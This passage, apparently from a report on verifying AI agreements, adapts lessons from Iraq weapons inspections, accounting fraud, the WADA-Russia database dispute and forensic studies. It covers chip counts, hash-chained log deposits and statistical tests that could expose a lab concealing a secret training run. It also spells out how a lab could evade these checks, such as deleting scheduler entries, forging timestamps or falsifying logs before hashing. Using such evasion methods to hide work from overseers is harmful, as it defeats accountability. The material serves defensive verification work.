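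The purchase records, together with Iraq's wish to end the sanctions, therefore forced Iraq to admit that the program existed and had produced agents. The defection led to the disclosure of the weapons, further agents and sites, and the documents. In its *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (December 1995), UNSCOM wrote that the new information had confirmed what it had believed for a considerable time. That seems fair for biological weapons, but it seems to overstate what UNSCOM had known about the rest. In its *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (June 1995), UNSCOM had been confident that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons. The farm documents and Iraq's later admissions then revealed that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale and that its main chemical weapons establishment had left at least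 $100 million of purchases undeclared.

### Missiles that Iraq built itself

The missile count went wrong in a different way. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and in April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had accounted for all of them. The import figure may well have been right, but it did not cover the engines for Scud-type missiles that Iraq had been making itself.

Iraq had also told inspectors that it secretly destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when the true number was 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had added the extra six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. Since UNSCOM could not determine how many engines Iraq had produced, it no longer had a firm basis for any missile total.

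An inspector who relies on one supplier's total can miss items the inspected party got elsewhere. That party can also hide items by overstating how many it has scrapped.

Transit countries may have useful records too. In late 1995 Jordan intercepted a large shipment of high-grade missile components on its way to Iraq. Iraq denied trying to buy them but acknowledged that some were already in the country.

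### The method in steps

UNSCOM's method, known as material accounting, rests on a simple subtraction:

unexplained amount = amount acquired − legitimate use − amount still held.

If Iraq's hospitals had drawn 0.2 tonnes a year from the 1988 imports for seven years, the result would be

39 − 1.4 − 22 ≈ 16 tonnes.

Inspectors can apply the same method to other goods in five steps:

1. Get sales records from suppliers, including canceled orders and requests for quotations. Ask the supplying countries' governments for export licenses and customs data, since a company may not answer a foreign inspector.
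2. Estimate how much the inspected party could legitimately need, from its own earlier figures or from similar organizations elsewhere.
3. Compare types, packaging and dates as well as quantities.
4. Count what the inspected party still has.
5. Ask for evidence about the remainder, and work out what else would be true if the explanation were true. Iraq's account of the riots implied that hospitals had run short of medium, but nobody had sent them more.

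The requests in step 1 can take years to answer. In 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases (UNSCOM 1999). An AI agreement could set a deadline for such replies, at least for the few countries that make advanced chips.

### When "unaccounted for" came to mean "still there"

Material accounting can show that an inspected party has not explained what happened to an item, but not that the party still has the item. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and claimed to have destroyed the documents as well. When it later told the truth about some of this destruction, it often could not prove its account.

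UNSCOM (1996) reported that "relatively minor, but highly significant" quantities remained unaccounted for. A UK Parliament briefing on chemical and biological weapons listed 17 tonnes of growth medium among the unaccounted-for items, a figure from before Iraq admitted producing any agents. UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, later used UNSCOM's 1999 list of open questions as a starting point for its own. By then the amount of unverified medium had fallen to about 2,160 kilograms, according to the Commonwealth Institute, presumably because Iraq's admitted production accounted for most of the rest.

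Early in 2003 Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that one of three important questions was how much of Iraq's banned weaponry might remain, according to a text of his speech on Al-Bab. By then the American and British governments were largely treating unexplained quantities as weapons that Iraq still held, and they invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which ran the search that followed, found no stockpiles and no conclusive evidence that Iraq had kept any smallpox virus, though it suspected that Iraq had meant to resume its biological program one day.

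Part of the trouble was that any error in the amounts acquired, used or held ends up in the remainder, which may be much smaller than those amounts. In 1998, for example, inspectors found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the document was right, about 6,000 more bombs should have been left in 1991, although nobody had found any extra bombs.

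UNSCOM also put the burden of proof on Iraq, which made sense because Iraq controlled the best evidence and had lied for years. That rule helps decide whether a country has met its obligations, but it is a poor way to estimate what the country has. Some of the remainders did deserve attention. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and the gas in them was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years.

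UNSCOM had made the opposite mistake in June 1995, when it accepted a plausible balance for chemical weapons. The balance was wrong because UNSCOM had largely taken Iraq's declared totals at face value.

### Chip orders and serial numbers

Accelerators suit material accounting better than growth medium does. Bacteria consume the medium, so a used-up drum leaves nothing to count, but an accelerator is still there after a training run. Only a few companies design advanced accelerators, and each chip or board has a serial number. The subtraction becomes

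missing accelerators = delivered − returned or scrapped − present.

Suppose suppliers report delivering 12,400 accelerators to the lab that owns the example site. The lab returned 300 under warranty and says it scrapped 100, and inspectors count 10,000 at the site. That leaves 2,000 missing, as many as the hidden run used. Because inspectors know the serial numbers, they can ask the lab where each missing chip is and ask the suppliers whether anyone has sent one in for repair.

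Inspectors should read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips from both the label and the chip's own software, since a label is easy to copy. They should also ask the repair center directly to confirm the returns. Scrapped chips need the same care as Iraq's scrapped missiles, so the lab could be required to keep them in a sealed room until the next visit, which would cost it little.

Iraq's purchases suggest several ways a chip count could fail. TSMID bought growth medium in the name of the Ministry of Health, and a lab could buy accelerators through a subsidiary, a leasing company or a friendly university. Inspectors should therefore ask the named recipient whether it ordered the goods and still has them. Iraq also gave the seller of a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, a false end-user certificate that named the wrong site and organization. The delivery address in a chip supplier's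 records may also be false, so inspectors have to visit a sample of addresses. Chips may also be resold several times, and the manufacturer may know only the first owner.

Even a perfect count would not reveal the example site's hidden run, which used only accelerators that the lab had declared.

### Network equipment, power, data and software

UNSCOM sometimes counted one item by counting another that came with it. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 R-400 bombs, but inspectors could not account for about 500 of them because of the state of the remains. UNSCOM therefore asked for records of the bombs' parachute tail sections, which would give the maximum number of bombs Iraq could have produced.

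Network switches could serve the same purpose for accelerators. In a common layout, each switch has 64 ports. A lower layer of switches uses 32 ports to connect to accelerators and 32 to connect to an upper layer. A cluster of 2,048 accelerators then needs

2,048 ÷ 32 = 64 lower switches, and 2,048 ÷ 64 = 32 upper switches,

for a total of 96, along with more than 4,000 cable links. If a lab bought switches for 12,000 accelerators and has 10,000, the inspectors should ask about the rest. The lab might have bought them as spares or for a planned expansion. It could also have built a slower network with fewer switches, so the count gives only a rough estimate.

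A second site running 2,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each would draw 2.8 megawatts. The owner would normally need an agreement with the utility for a connection that large, as well as transformers, cooling equipment and probably backup generators. Inspectors can ask the utility and the equipment makers for contracts in the lab's name. A lab that rents space in somebody else's data center doesn't sign the power contract, but it pays rent, and its contract with the landlord probably states how much power it may use.

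Payments to data vendors can help expose a fictitious job logged to hide a real one. Labs pay outside companies for human-written examples, ratings of model answers and practice tasks for training agents. If the log lists 2,000 accelerators as training a permitted medical model, a genuine project would probably have left contracts, delivery records and invoices for medical data. Their absence is suspicious but not conclusive, because the lab could have collected the data itself or had it for years.

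Software licenses are less useful because labs run many of their most important programs, including Slurm, without paying for a license. But some commercial products charge by the accelerator or server, and monitoring companies may charge for each machine that sends them data, so their invoices contain an outside count of the lab's machines. If a bill covers 1,500 servers and the lab has declared 1,250, inspectors can ask about the other 250. This check mainly catches careless labs, since a lab that wants to hide servers can leave the software off them.

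### What payroll can show

Payroll records show who worked at the lab and when. Tax authorities usually have their own copy, so the lab would find it hard to delete an employee from them later. Inspectors can use these records to choose whom to interview, including people who have left.

Investigators can also compare the payroll list with the job log. If a log entry names a person who resigned in March as the author of experiments in May, the entry is wrong, perhaps because a program was still using an old account. An entry that names a current employee passes this test even if someone else did the work. Contractors need a separate check because the lab may receive one invoice for a whole team, but the contracting company can supply names and hours.

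More ambitiously, inspectors could look for labs that produce too much research for the size of their staff, which might indicate that AI systems are doing the work. In the earlier example of automated research, agents launched 375 experiments a day. Suppose the lab has 40 researchers who used to launch two experiments a day each, or 80 in all. The rate would have risen almost fivefold with no new staff, and inspectors could reasonably ask why.

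The increase might have an innocent explanation, such as a researcher's script, smaller experiments or faster chips. The rule may also allow people to use AI assistants, which make them more productive without putting AI systems in charge. Research output is hard to count too, because one experiment may matter more than ten others and a lab can keep its best results to itself. Even Anthropic's internal evidence left METR unsure, and payroll records are far less detailed.

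Iraq's biological program suggests that staff numbers are a poor guide to output. In April 1995 Iraq claimed that ten people had done all the work and produced ten research papers. That claim was false and did not fit with 39 tonnes of growth medium. But the real program was also small at first, according to a later Iraqi account that UNSCOM had not verified. By that account, eight people with one 450-liter fermenter produced botulinum toxin at a plant in Taji for at least six months in 1988. An inspector who checked only the plant's payroll would have found nothing unusual.

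A lab can also spoil the comparison without hiring anyone. To bring the rate back to two experiments per person, the example lab would need about 190 researchers instead of 40. It could falsely claim that 150 existing employees from other teams had worked on the project. Their pay and the payroll total would stay the same, because payroll doesn't record what people worked on. Hiring another 150 researchers at an illustrative $500,000 a year would cost around $9 million for 45 days, twice the cost of renting the accelerators for the hidden run.

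Changes over time may be more informative than any single ratio. If a lab dismissed half its researchers and its experiments continued at the same rate, day and night, inspectors would have good reason to check who approved the work. This sign would not appear if a lab kept all its staff while AI agents took over the work.

### Which payments are large enough to notice

Even a complete list of a lab's payments would not reveal every hidden run, because some runs cost so little extra. The example site's hidden run added 2.4 GWh of electricity, including cooling. At an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour, that comes to

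2,400 MWh × $70 ≈ $170,000.

The site's electricity bill for the 90 days would be about $1.6 million, so the hidden run accounts for roughly a tenth of it. A 10% rise in the price of power would raise the bill by about as much, and a lab with several sites might pay for them all together. Inspectors should therefore work from the utility's kilowatt-hours and use the payments only to find meters they didn't know about.

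The table compares this cost with others for a hypothetical lab that spends $1 billion a year, or $250 million in 90 days. The assumed costs are $30,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, another 10% for network equipment, and $500,000 a year per engineer.

| What the lab pays for | Cost | Share of 90-day spending |
|---|---|---|
| Storing three checkpoints for a month | $72 | Almost nothing |
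| Extra electricity for the hidden run | $170,000 | 0.07% |
| Ten engineers for 45 days | $620,000 | 0.25% |
| Renting 2,000 accelerators for 45 days | $4.3 million | 1.7% |
| Network equipment for 2,000 accelerators | $6 million | 2.4% |
| Buying 2,000 accelerators | $60 million | 24% |

The top three would not stand out from ordinary variations in spending, and the lab would probably have paid the engineers anyway. A lab that already owns its accelerators, has data it can reuse and employs a few trusted engineers can therefore train a secret model without making any unusual payments.

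A lab that needs extra accelerators has a much harder time falsifying its records. An unexplained $60 million order would be obvious in the accounts of a lab this size. For a lab that spends $10 billion a year, the same order is only 2.4% of 90 days' spending, and an auditor who looked only at totals might miss it. But the supplier's list of serial numbers would still include 2,000 chips missing from the lab's own inventory.

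Rented computing lies in between, because a payment of $4.3 million to a new provider should stand out, but the same amount added to a bill that is already hundreds of millions probably would not. Inspectors should ask about any payment, however small, to a computing company that the lab has not declared.

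## Finding later edits in clocks, logs, databases and file systems

A lab that hides a run on accelerators it already owns may make no unusual payments, but it still has to keep the run out of its own records. If staff do this by editing the records afterwards, inspectors can look for inconsistent timestamps and for traces the edits may have left in databases and file systems.

### How machines keep time

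A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a small quartz crystal. No two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate, and an error of 20 parts per million is typical. An uncorrected clock with that error drifts by

86,400 seconds × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day,

or 78 seconds in 45 days.

Servers in a cluster correct the drift over the network. Each one regularly asks a time server for the time, measures how long the exchange took, and estimates that the reply took half that time to arrive. Suppose the exchange took 10 milliseconds and the reply gave the time as 105 milliseconds past noon. The true time on arrival was about 110 milliseconds past noon. If the server's clock showed 10 milliseconds past noon, it was 100 milliseconds slow, and the server would run the clock slightly fast until it caught up. Inside one building, this usually keeps clocks within a few milliseconds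 of one another.

Other equipment, such as power meters, network switches and door systems, often keeps worse time. It may use a different time server, or an installer may have set it by hand years ago. Some devices record only whole seconds. Others send their readings to a central system, which timestamps them on arrival. Genuine records of the same event should therefore disagree slightly, and each device's error should stay steady or change slowly.

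### Offsets, order and exact agreement

Suppose a rack meter's clock at the example site was correct at the start of the inspection period and gains about 1.7 seconds a day. When inspectors compare it with their reference clock on day 90, it is 156 seconds ahead. They can work out its earlier offsets from events that both the meter and the servers recorded, such as a restart or a brief dip in grid voltage. Now suppose the lab had replaced the meter's readings for days 11 to 55 with false ones and taken their times from the servers' logs.

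| Day | Offset in a genuine record | Offset after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 30 | 52 seconds | 0 |
| 50 | 86 seconds | 0 |
| 60 | 104 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 90 | 156 seconds | 156 seconds |

The false readings stand out because their timestamps match the servers' clocks exactly. The jumps in offset at each end show when the replacement starts and stops. A forger who knew about the drift could add it, but a perfectly steady drift could still stand out, because a crystal's rate changes a little with temperature and genuine offsets wander around a straight line. The check fails if the lab kept the meter's original times and changed only the power figures.

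Inspectors should also look for records that put an effect before its cause. A job can't write an output file before it starts, and a server can't run jobs before anyone has installed it. The clocks' known offsets limit the precision of this test. If a file's timestamp is two seconds earlier than its job's recorded start and the two clocks differ by three seconds, the order means nothing, but a two-day gap between the timestamps needs an explanation.

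### Dating a record by the power grid

Some outside events reach every device in a region at once, so we can use them to date a record without relying on anyone's clock. The best studied are changes in the frequency of the electricity supply. Grids nominally run at 50 or 60 hertz, but the frequency varies by less than about a tenth of a hertz as demand changes, and the variation is almost identical across the whole grid. A few minutes of this variation form a pattern that is unlikely to recur exactly.

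Li, Tan and Yau (2017), in *Natural Timestamping Using Powerline Electromagnetic Radiation*, tested how precisely such a pattern can date a recording. Their sensors picked up the weak field around power cables, so they didn't need to be plugged in. The procedure had three steps:

1. A sensor records the frequency for five or ten minutes.
2. A computer slides this trace along one hour of reference readings, taken from a wall socket by a device with an accurate clock.
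3. The position where the two differ least gives the time of the recording.

At five sites up to 24 kilometers apart, the better sensor had a median error of about 50 milliseconds, and its error stayed below roughly 250 milliseconds in 95% of cases. For a very simple sensor, the figures were about 150 and 780 milliseconds. An inspector testing a meter's clock needs far less precision than that. But the researchers already knew which hour each trace came from. Searching 90 days would mean checking 2,160 hours instead of one, with more chances of a false match. A meter that stores one rounded frequency reading a minute would also need a longer trace.

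Forensic laboratories use the same effect to date audio and video recordings. Mains hum leaks into microphones, and fluorescent lights flicker at twice the grid's frequency, so footage from a data hall's security cameras may also contain the pattern. Other natural signals are less useful indoors. According to Li and colleagues, sunlight can date a recording only to within minutes, and a method based on the earth's small, constant tremors works only with seismic sensors.

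At an AI lab, this check would mainly catch reused data. If staff concealed the run by copying a quiet week's meter readings over a busy week's, and the meter also stored the frequency, the copied frequencies would belong to the wrong week. The lab could avoid this by copying the right week's frequencies from any other meter on the same grid, so a match is much weaker evidence that the readings are real than a mismatch is that they were altered.

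### Computer Associates and the faxed contracts

A forger can also remove the time from a record. Between 1998 and 2000, the American software company Computer Associates kept its books open for several days after each quarter ended to meet Wall Street's earnings forecasts. An SEC complaint (2004) alleged that the company recorded more than $3.3 billion in revenue from at least 363 contracts too early. Many of the contracts had a signature date from the old quarter already printed on them.

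The customers often returned contracts by fax, and fax machines print the date and time on each page. In a 2004 filing, the company acknowledged that former executives and other staff had been "cleaning up" contracts, which included removing these time stamps before the outside auditors saw the contracts. The former chief executive later pleaded guilty and received a 12-year prison sentence.

The auditors could not have relied on customers' copies of the contracts to expose the scheme, because those copies might have had the same false printed date. They would have had to ask customers when they actually signed, or for their records of sending the fax. A faxed contract with no fax stamp was also a reason to ask.

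If a lab exports a job log to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet may give each job's start and end times but leave out when the database stored the entry. Inspectors should copy the database itself and find out why any details that the system records automatically are missing from the export.

### What a deleted job leaves behind

Suppose, as in the backup example, that the scheduler logged the hidden run and an administrator deleted its entries on day 56. With a failure about every 25 hours, the run would have restarted about 43 times, so the administrator would have had to delete about 44 entries.

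Schedulers number jobs in order, so the deletion would leave 44 gaps spread over 45 days. Other records may still contain the missing numbers. Slurm, for example, names each job's output file after its number by default, and the servers' own logs contain the numbers too. If the lab renumbered the later jobs to close the gaps, it would have to change all those records as well.

Row numbers can help reveal an invented database entry. Databases usually give each new row the next number, so the dates should rise along with the row numbers. If someone added a job on day 56 and dated it day 20, its row number would fall among those of the entries from day 56.

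Most databases also write every change to a transaction log so they can recover after a crash. This log would show the deletion itself and when it happened, but it may not be kept for long. MySQL, a common database program, keeps its log of changes for 30 days by default, so the record of a deletion on day 56 would have been removed about four days before the inspectors arrived on day 90.

Deleted rows may survive in a database's files. When someone deletes a row, the database program typically marks its space as free and overwrites it only when it needs the room. Until then, forensic software can sometimes read the old contents. The row may last only hours in a busy table but months in a quiet one.

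Many sites run a replica, a second copy of the database that automatically receives every change. It usually repeats a deletion within seconds, so it is a poor substitute for a backup. But it is useful if the administrator bypassed the database program and altered its files directly, because the replica would not have received that change. Inspectors should also look for older extracts, such as a monthly usage report or the emails that a scheduler sends when a job finishes.

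File systems keep several dates for each file. Linux records when the file's contents last changed and when its properties, including its dates, last changed. The file's owner can set the first date to any day with an ordinary command, but doing so updates the second to the present. A log file whose contents supposedly last changed on day 40 but whose properties changed on day 56 is therefore worth investigating. Many file systems also keep a journal of recent changes, but on a busy Linux server it may cover only minutes or hours.

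Access logs may show which administrator logged in on day 56 and used special privileges. They are most useful when the lab immediately sends them to a separate system or an outside security company, where the database administrator can't edit them.

Every one of these signs can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Times wrong by exactly one or more hours | A wrong time zone or daylight saving setting | Whether all entries from that device have the same shift |
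| Dates of 1 January 1970 | A clock that nobody had set, since many systems count time from that day | Whether the device had just lost power |
| Missing job numbers | Failed database writes, or a rule that removes old entries | Whether other records mention the missing numbers |
| Many files created on one day | A migration to new disks | Purchase and installation records for the disks |
| A log that begins abruptly | Log rotation, in which the system starts a new file and deletes the oldest | Whether similar servers lost the same period |
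| A block of recent entries missing | Somebody restored the database from a backup after a failure | Repair tickets, and whether every user's jobs disappeared |
| File properties changed after the contents | A restored backup or a change of permissions | Whether neighboring files changed at the same moment |

An innocent cause of missing records usually affects everything on a system. A restored database loses the records of every job from the affected hours, whereas deleting the hidden run would remove the records of jobs on the same 250 servers and leave everyone else's intact.

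### How often analysts catch a forgery

A group of German researchers has measured how well people can tell edited computer evidence from genuine evidence. In the first experiment, graduate students altered a copy of a computer's disk to make it look as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures (Freiling and Hösch, 2018, *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*). Each student then received a disk copy and had to decide whether it was forged or genuine.

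Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard*, used the same idea with copies of a computer's working memory, in which students planted a fake network connection. They also had professionals at a conference judge the copies. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, reversed the task by having students remove traces of a real website visit.

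| What the forgers did | Who judged | Forgeries detected | Genuine images recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted a website visit | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Planted a connection in memory | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Planted a connection in memory | 15 professional teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Removed a website visit, first attempt | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Removed a website visit, second attempt | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
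| Removed a website visit, second attempt | 14 professional teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Hiding a training run resembles the removal task, in which the professionals did only moderately better than guessing. Of the 51 images they called forged, 17 were genuine. An inspector who relied on that kind of evidence alone would accuse too many honest labs.

The figures are rough guides at best. The researchers had trouble running the removal experiments and concluded that such tests are noisy and hard to control. Students made all the forgeries, and the judges knew that some images were false, which real inspectors would not know. Each image came from a single computer, whereas a forger at the example site would have to make the records of 250 servers agree, but might have a skilled team and months to do it.

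The two best professional teams disagreed about whether a perfect forgery is possible. One of them had prepared by trying to recreate the image for comparison. Inspectors could similarly ask an administrator to run a small test job and delete it from the log, then check what traces the deletion left on the lab's own systems. Without this test, they won't know whether finding no traces means that nobody edited the log or that edits there leave none.

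*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) examines why forgery is difficult. It describes ten students who had two weeks to reverse the apparent order of an email's arrival and some downloads on a running Windows computer. Their tools left new traces. Several students tried to erase those traces but created more, and one described this as a "chain of issues". One student accidentally gave every changed record the same time, and others left some file dates unchanged. Two considered deleting an entire system log but decided its absence would look too suspicious.

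Three of the students chose not to edit the email, partly because the mail server might hold a true copy. This suggests that outside copies can discourage editing as well as expose it, though the study didn't measure how many of the forgeries an examiner would have caught.

### The Moscow laboratory's database

An outside copy had this role in a dispute between Russia and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport. According to WADA (2021), a centralized scheme in Russia reported positive tests as negative from at least 2011 to 2015. A whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. It contained suspected positives that the laboratory had never reported to WADA, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's ruling in *CAS 2020/A/6834 Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024).

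WADA also required the laboratory's own data as a condition when it reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in September 2018. Its experts entered the laboratory on 10 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes in a week. WADA now had two versions of the same database, one of which the laboratory had been unable to alter for years.

WADA alleged that someone had altered the data before its experts copied it. Doping.nl's summary of the case, *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, lists most of the traces described above. The list includes back-dating, deleted database records and backups, replaced databases, formatted disks, and command logs from which particular user commands had disappeared.

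According to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), Russian authorities claimed that the database server had constantly used three particular disks. WADA's investigators answered that everything on each disk had a creation date from a single day, either in August 2015 or in July 2016. A server in constant use should create files on many different days. Copying old files onto a new disk could produce the same pattern, but the authorities had not given that explanation.

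RUSADA denied any manipulation. In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport considered whether manipulation was more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. It found that the data WADA received was not authentic and that Russian authorities had manipulated it extensively.

WADA was lucky to have a whistleblower. An agreement on AI could require labs in advance to deposit hashes of their logs, which would serve part of the same purpose without revealing any secrets.

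### A hash chain on five entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. Real systems use SHA-256, but a toy formula makes the steps visible:

new hash = last two digits of (7 × previous hash + entry).

Suppose a log lists the accelerator-hours used by five jobs, and its hash chain starts from 0. The last column shows what the hashes would be if the lab later changed job 3 from 768 hours to 160.

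| Job | Accelerator-hours | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 7 × 0 + 512 = 512 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 64 | 7 × 12 + 64 = 148 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 768 | 7 × 48 + 768 = 1,104 | 04 | 96 |
| 4 | 144 | 7 × 4 + 144 = 172 | 72 | 16 |
| 5 | 330 | 7 × 72 + 330 = 834 | 34 | 42 |

If the lab changes only the entry, an inspector who repeats the calculation gets 96 for job 3 but finds 04 in the log. If the lab corrects that hash as well, the logged hash for job 4 no longer matches. To hide the change, the lab has to recalculate every hash from job 3 to the end.

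The log's owner can do this easily, because a computer can recalculate the SHA-256 chain for a million entries in seconds. The rebuilt chain is internally consistent, so an inspector who sees only the lab's copy can't distinguish it from the original. But if the lab had given an outsider the final hash, 34, on the evening it wrote the log, the change would be obvious because the rebuilt chain would end in 42.

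The toy formula has only 100 possible hashes, so a forger could easily find a different figure for job 3 that leaves every recorded hash unchanged. SHA-256 has about 10^77, far too many to search.

### Checking one entry with a hash tree

A chain has a practical drawback. To check job 3 against the final hash, the inspector has to see every later entry too. A hash tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With the same toy formula, and the left hash of each pair in place of the previous hash, the five jobs give a tree in four steps:

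1. Hash each entry separately. Here that just means taking its last two digits, which gives 12, 64, 68, 44 and 30.
2. Combine the first four in pairs. Jobs 1 and 2 give 7 × 12 + 64 = 148, or 48. Jobs 3 and 4 give 7 × 68 + 44 = 520, or 20. Job 5 has no partner and waits.
3. Combine those two results: 7 × 48 + 20 = 356, or 56.
4. Combine that with job 5: 7 × 56 + 30 = 422, or 22. This last hash is called the root.

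Suppose the lab deposited the root, 22, and an inspector later wants to see only job 3. The lab shows the entry, 768, and three hashes: 44 for job 4, 48 for jobs 1 and 2 together, and 30 for job 5. The inspector calculates 68, then 20, then 56, then 22, which matches the deposit. With a real hash function, the inspector learns nothing useful about the other jobs if the lab added a secret random number to each entry to prevent anyone from testing guesses. In a log of a million entries, the lab would need to show only 20 hashes.

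Hash trees suit inspections that draw server-days at random, where inspectors need to verify a few entries without reading the whole log. The method is well established, and web browsers already use it to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

### Depositing a hash every day

At midnight each day, the lab would calculate the root for that day's log and send it to an outside body, which would record when it arrived. The deposits for the 90-day inspection period would total 5,760 characters, or about two printed pages. If each day's log also includes the previous day's root, every deposit confirms all the earlier days as well, so losing one to a network failure does little damage.

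If the example site had done this, deleting the hidden run on day 56 would have been useless, because the lab's log would no longer have matched any of the deposits from days 11 to 55. An inspector could have found the mismatch in minutes without knowing anything about electricity or storage. To keep the run out of the log, the lab would have had to falsify the log before midnight on each of those 45 days, without knowing which other records inspectors would compare it with.

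The arrangement needs a few rules to work:

- The recipients must be outside the lab's control, and under a treaty outside its government's. There should be at least two, and they should compare what they receive. Otherwise a lab could keep two versions of the log and deposit a hash of each with a different body.
- The lab has to correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. If staff overwrite the old entry, an honest correction looks the same as a forgery. Inspectors also get a useful list of everything the lab has corrected.
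- The lab should deposit hashes for the records that inspectors would compare with the log, such as server meter readings, switch counters and access records.
- The lab must keep the records themselves. A hash that doesn't match shows that something changed, but it can't restore the original, and a single damaged character on a disk has the same effect as a deliberate edit. Deposits for each hour or each server would narrow down where the change is, and a backup might then show what it was.

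Deposits can't reveal false entries or deletions made before the lab calculates the day's hash at midnight. Schneider and colleagues point out the same gap in police evidence. If the lab ran the hidden training outside the scheduler, or removed each entry before midnight, all 90 deposits would match. Inspectors would then know only that the false log hadn't changed since the lab hashed it.

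## Testing statistically whether job logs were invented

A lab could get false entries past a daily hash deposit by writing them into the log before midnight, but it would have to make them up. Real computing produces uneven records, because jobs crash at odd times, a few bad servers cause much of the failures, and researchers go home at night. People who invent figures, or write simple programs to do it, tend to make them too regular or repetitive. Investigators of accounting fraud and research misconduct have tests for such flaws, and inspectors could try them on a job log.

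These tests are designed to detect invented entries, so they are of little use for finding missing ones. If the lab ran the example site's hidden training outside the scheduler, or deleted the log entries for it, the remaining entries are genuine and will normally pass. The tests would help if the lab had added fictitious jobs to make the logged hours match the electricity used.

### Five tests and their cases

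In many collections of numbers, such as invoice amounts, more values begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that should begin with the digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The law works best when the values span several orders of magnitude and nothing caps them. In 1993 an Arizona court convicted a manager in the state treasurer's office who had written 23 checks to a bogus supplier. More than 90% of the amounts began with 7, 8 or 9, and most were just under $100,000. The accounting researcher Mark Nigrini later used the checks to illustrate the law, though the manager was not caught that way.

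Honest figures can fail a test based on Benford's law. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) warned that true case counts break the law when the same numbers keep recurring, as happens early in an epidemic, so the study used only periods when counts were rising. Forgers who know the law can also pass the test by choosing digits that fit it. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) derive new tests to catch people who do this in customs declarations.

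When an instrument measures something to several digits, the last digit is close to random, so each of the ten digits should appear there about equally often. Suppose 160 of 1,000 logged run times, in seconds, end in 0, instead of the expected 100 or so. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 100,000 tries, but software that rounds to the nearest ten seconds would make every run time end in 0.

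*Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (Pitt and Hill, 2013) used digit tests on several hundred experiments to compare one laboratory worker's numbers with those of nine colleagues and three outside laboratories. It concluded that chance could not plausibly explain the patterns in his numbers. However, university and federal inquiries had found too little evidence of misconduct, and courts had rejected a lawsuit that Hill brought over the research. Inspectors could still use the same kind of comparison, because genuine logs from a suspicious 45-day period should resemble the same lab's logs from other months.

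A third test looks for too little variation. In 2012 two psychologists resigned after the researcher Uri Simonsohn pointed out that results in their papers were implausibly alike. Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, applied the idea to official counts of Covid deaths. In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 deaths a day. Kobak compared these counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events and has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) equal to its mean. The Russian figures had a mean of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6, and only 7 of a million simulated weeks varied less.

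Kobak flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. He also compared each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal level, with its reported Covid deaths. Of the ten countries with the highest ratio of excess to reported deaths, the top eight had figures that varied too little, which suggests that the test was finding something real. The test also flagged 82 of Russia's 85 regions, many of them for much longer than the country as a whole. Inspectors should likewise test groups of servers separately, since the total for a site may look normal when its parts do not.

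Investigators also look for duplicated sequences. In 2021, researchers examining an Egyptian trial of ivermectin as a Covid treatment found that dozens of patient records appeared to be copies of others, and the website that had posted the paper withdrew it. This test works only when genuine values vary randomly enough to make long repeats unlikely. The same hour-long sequence of power readings on two different days would be hard to explain, but idle machines could easily produce matching hours of 0% utilization.

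Some summary figures are arithmetically impossible. A monthly report cannot correctly give an average of 3.38 failures a day over 30 days, because 101 failures average 3.37 a day and 102 average 3.40. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced this check for psychology papers in 2016, and about half of the 71 papers they could test contained at least one impossible average. Nine teams shared their data, which confirmed errors in all nine cases, but a misreported average is not evidence of fraud by itself. A lab's report could fail the check for an innocent reason, such as leaving out a day when the monitoring system was down.

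### What genuine cluster logs look like

Several operators have published data about their clusters that show what an inspector should expect. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes six months of work in 2023 on two clusters, with 4,704 accelerators in total, at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center. The median job lasted two minutes, and about 40% of jobs failed. In one cluster, evaluations (short tests of a model) made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of accelerator time, while large training jobs made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of the time. Accelerator utilization was mostly near 0% or 100%.

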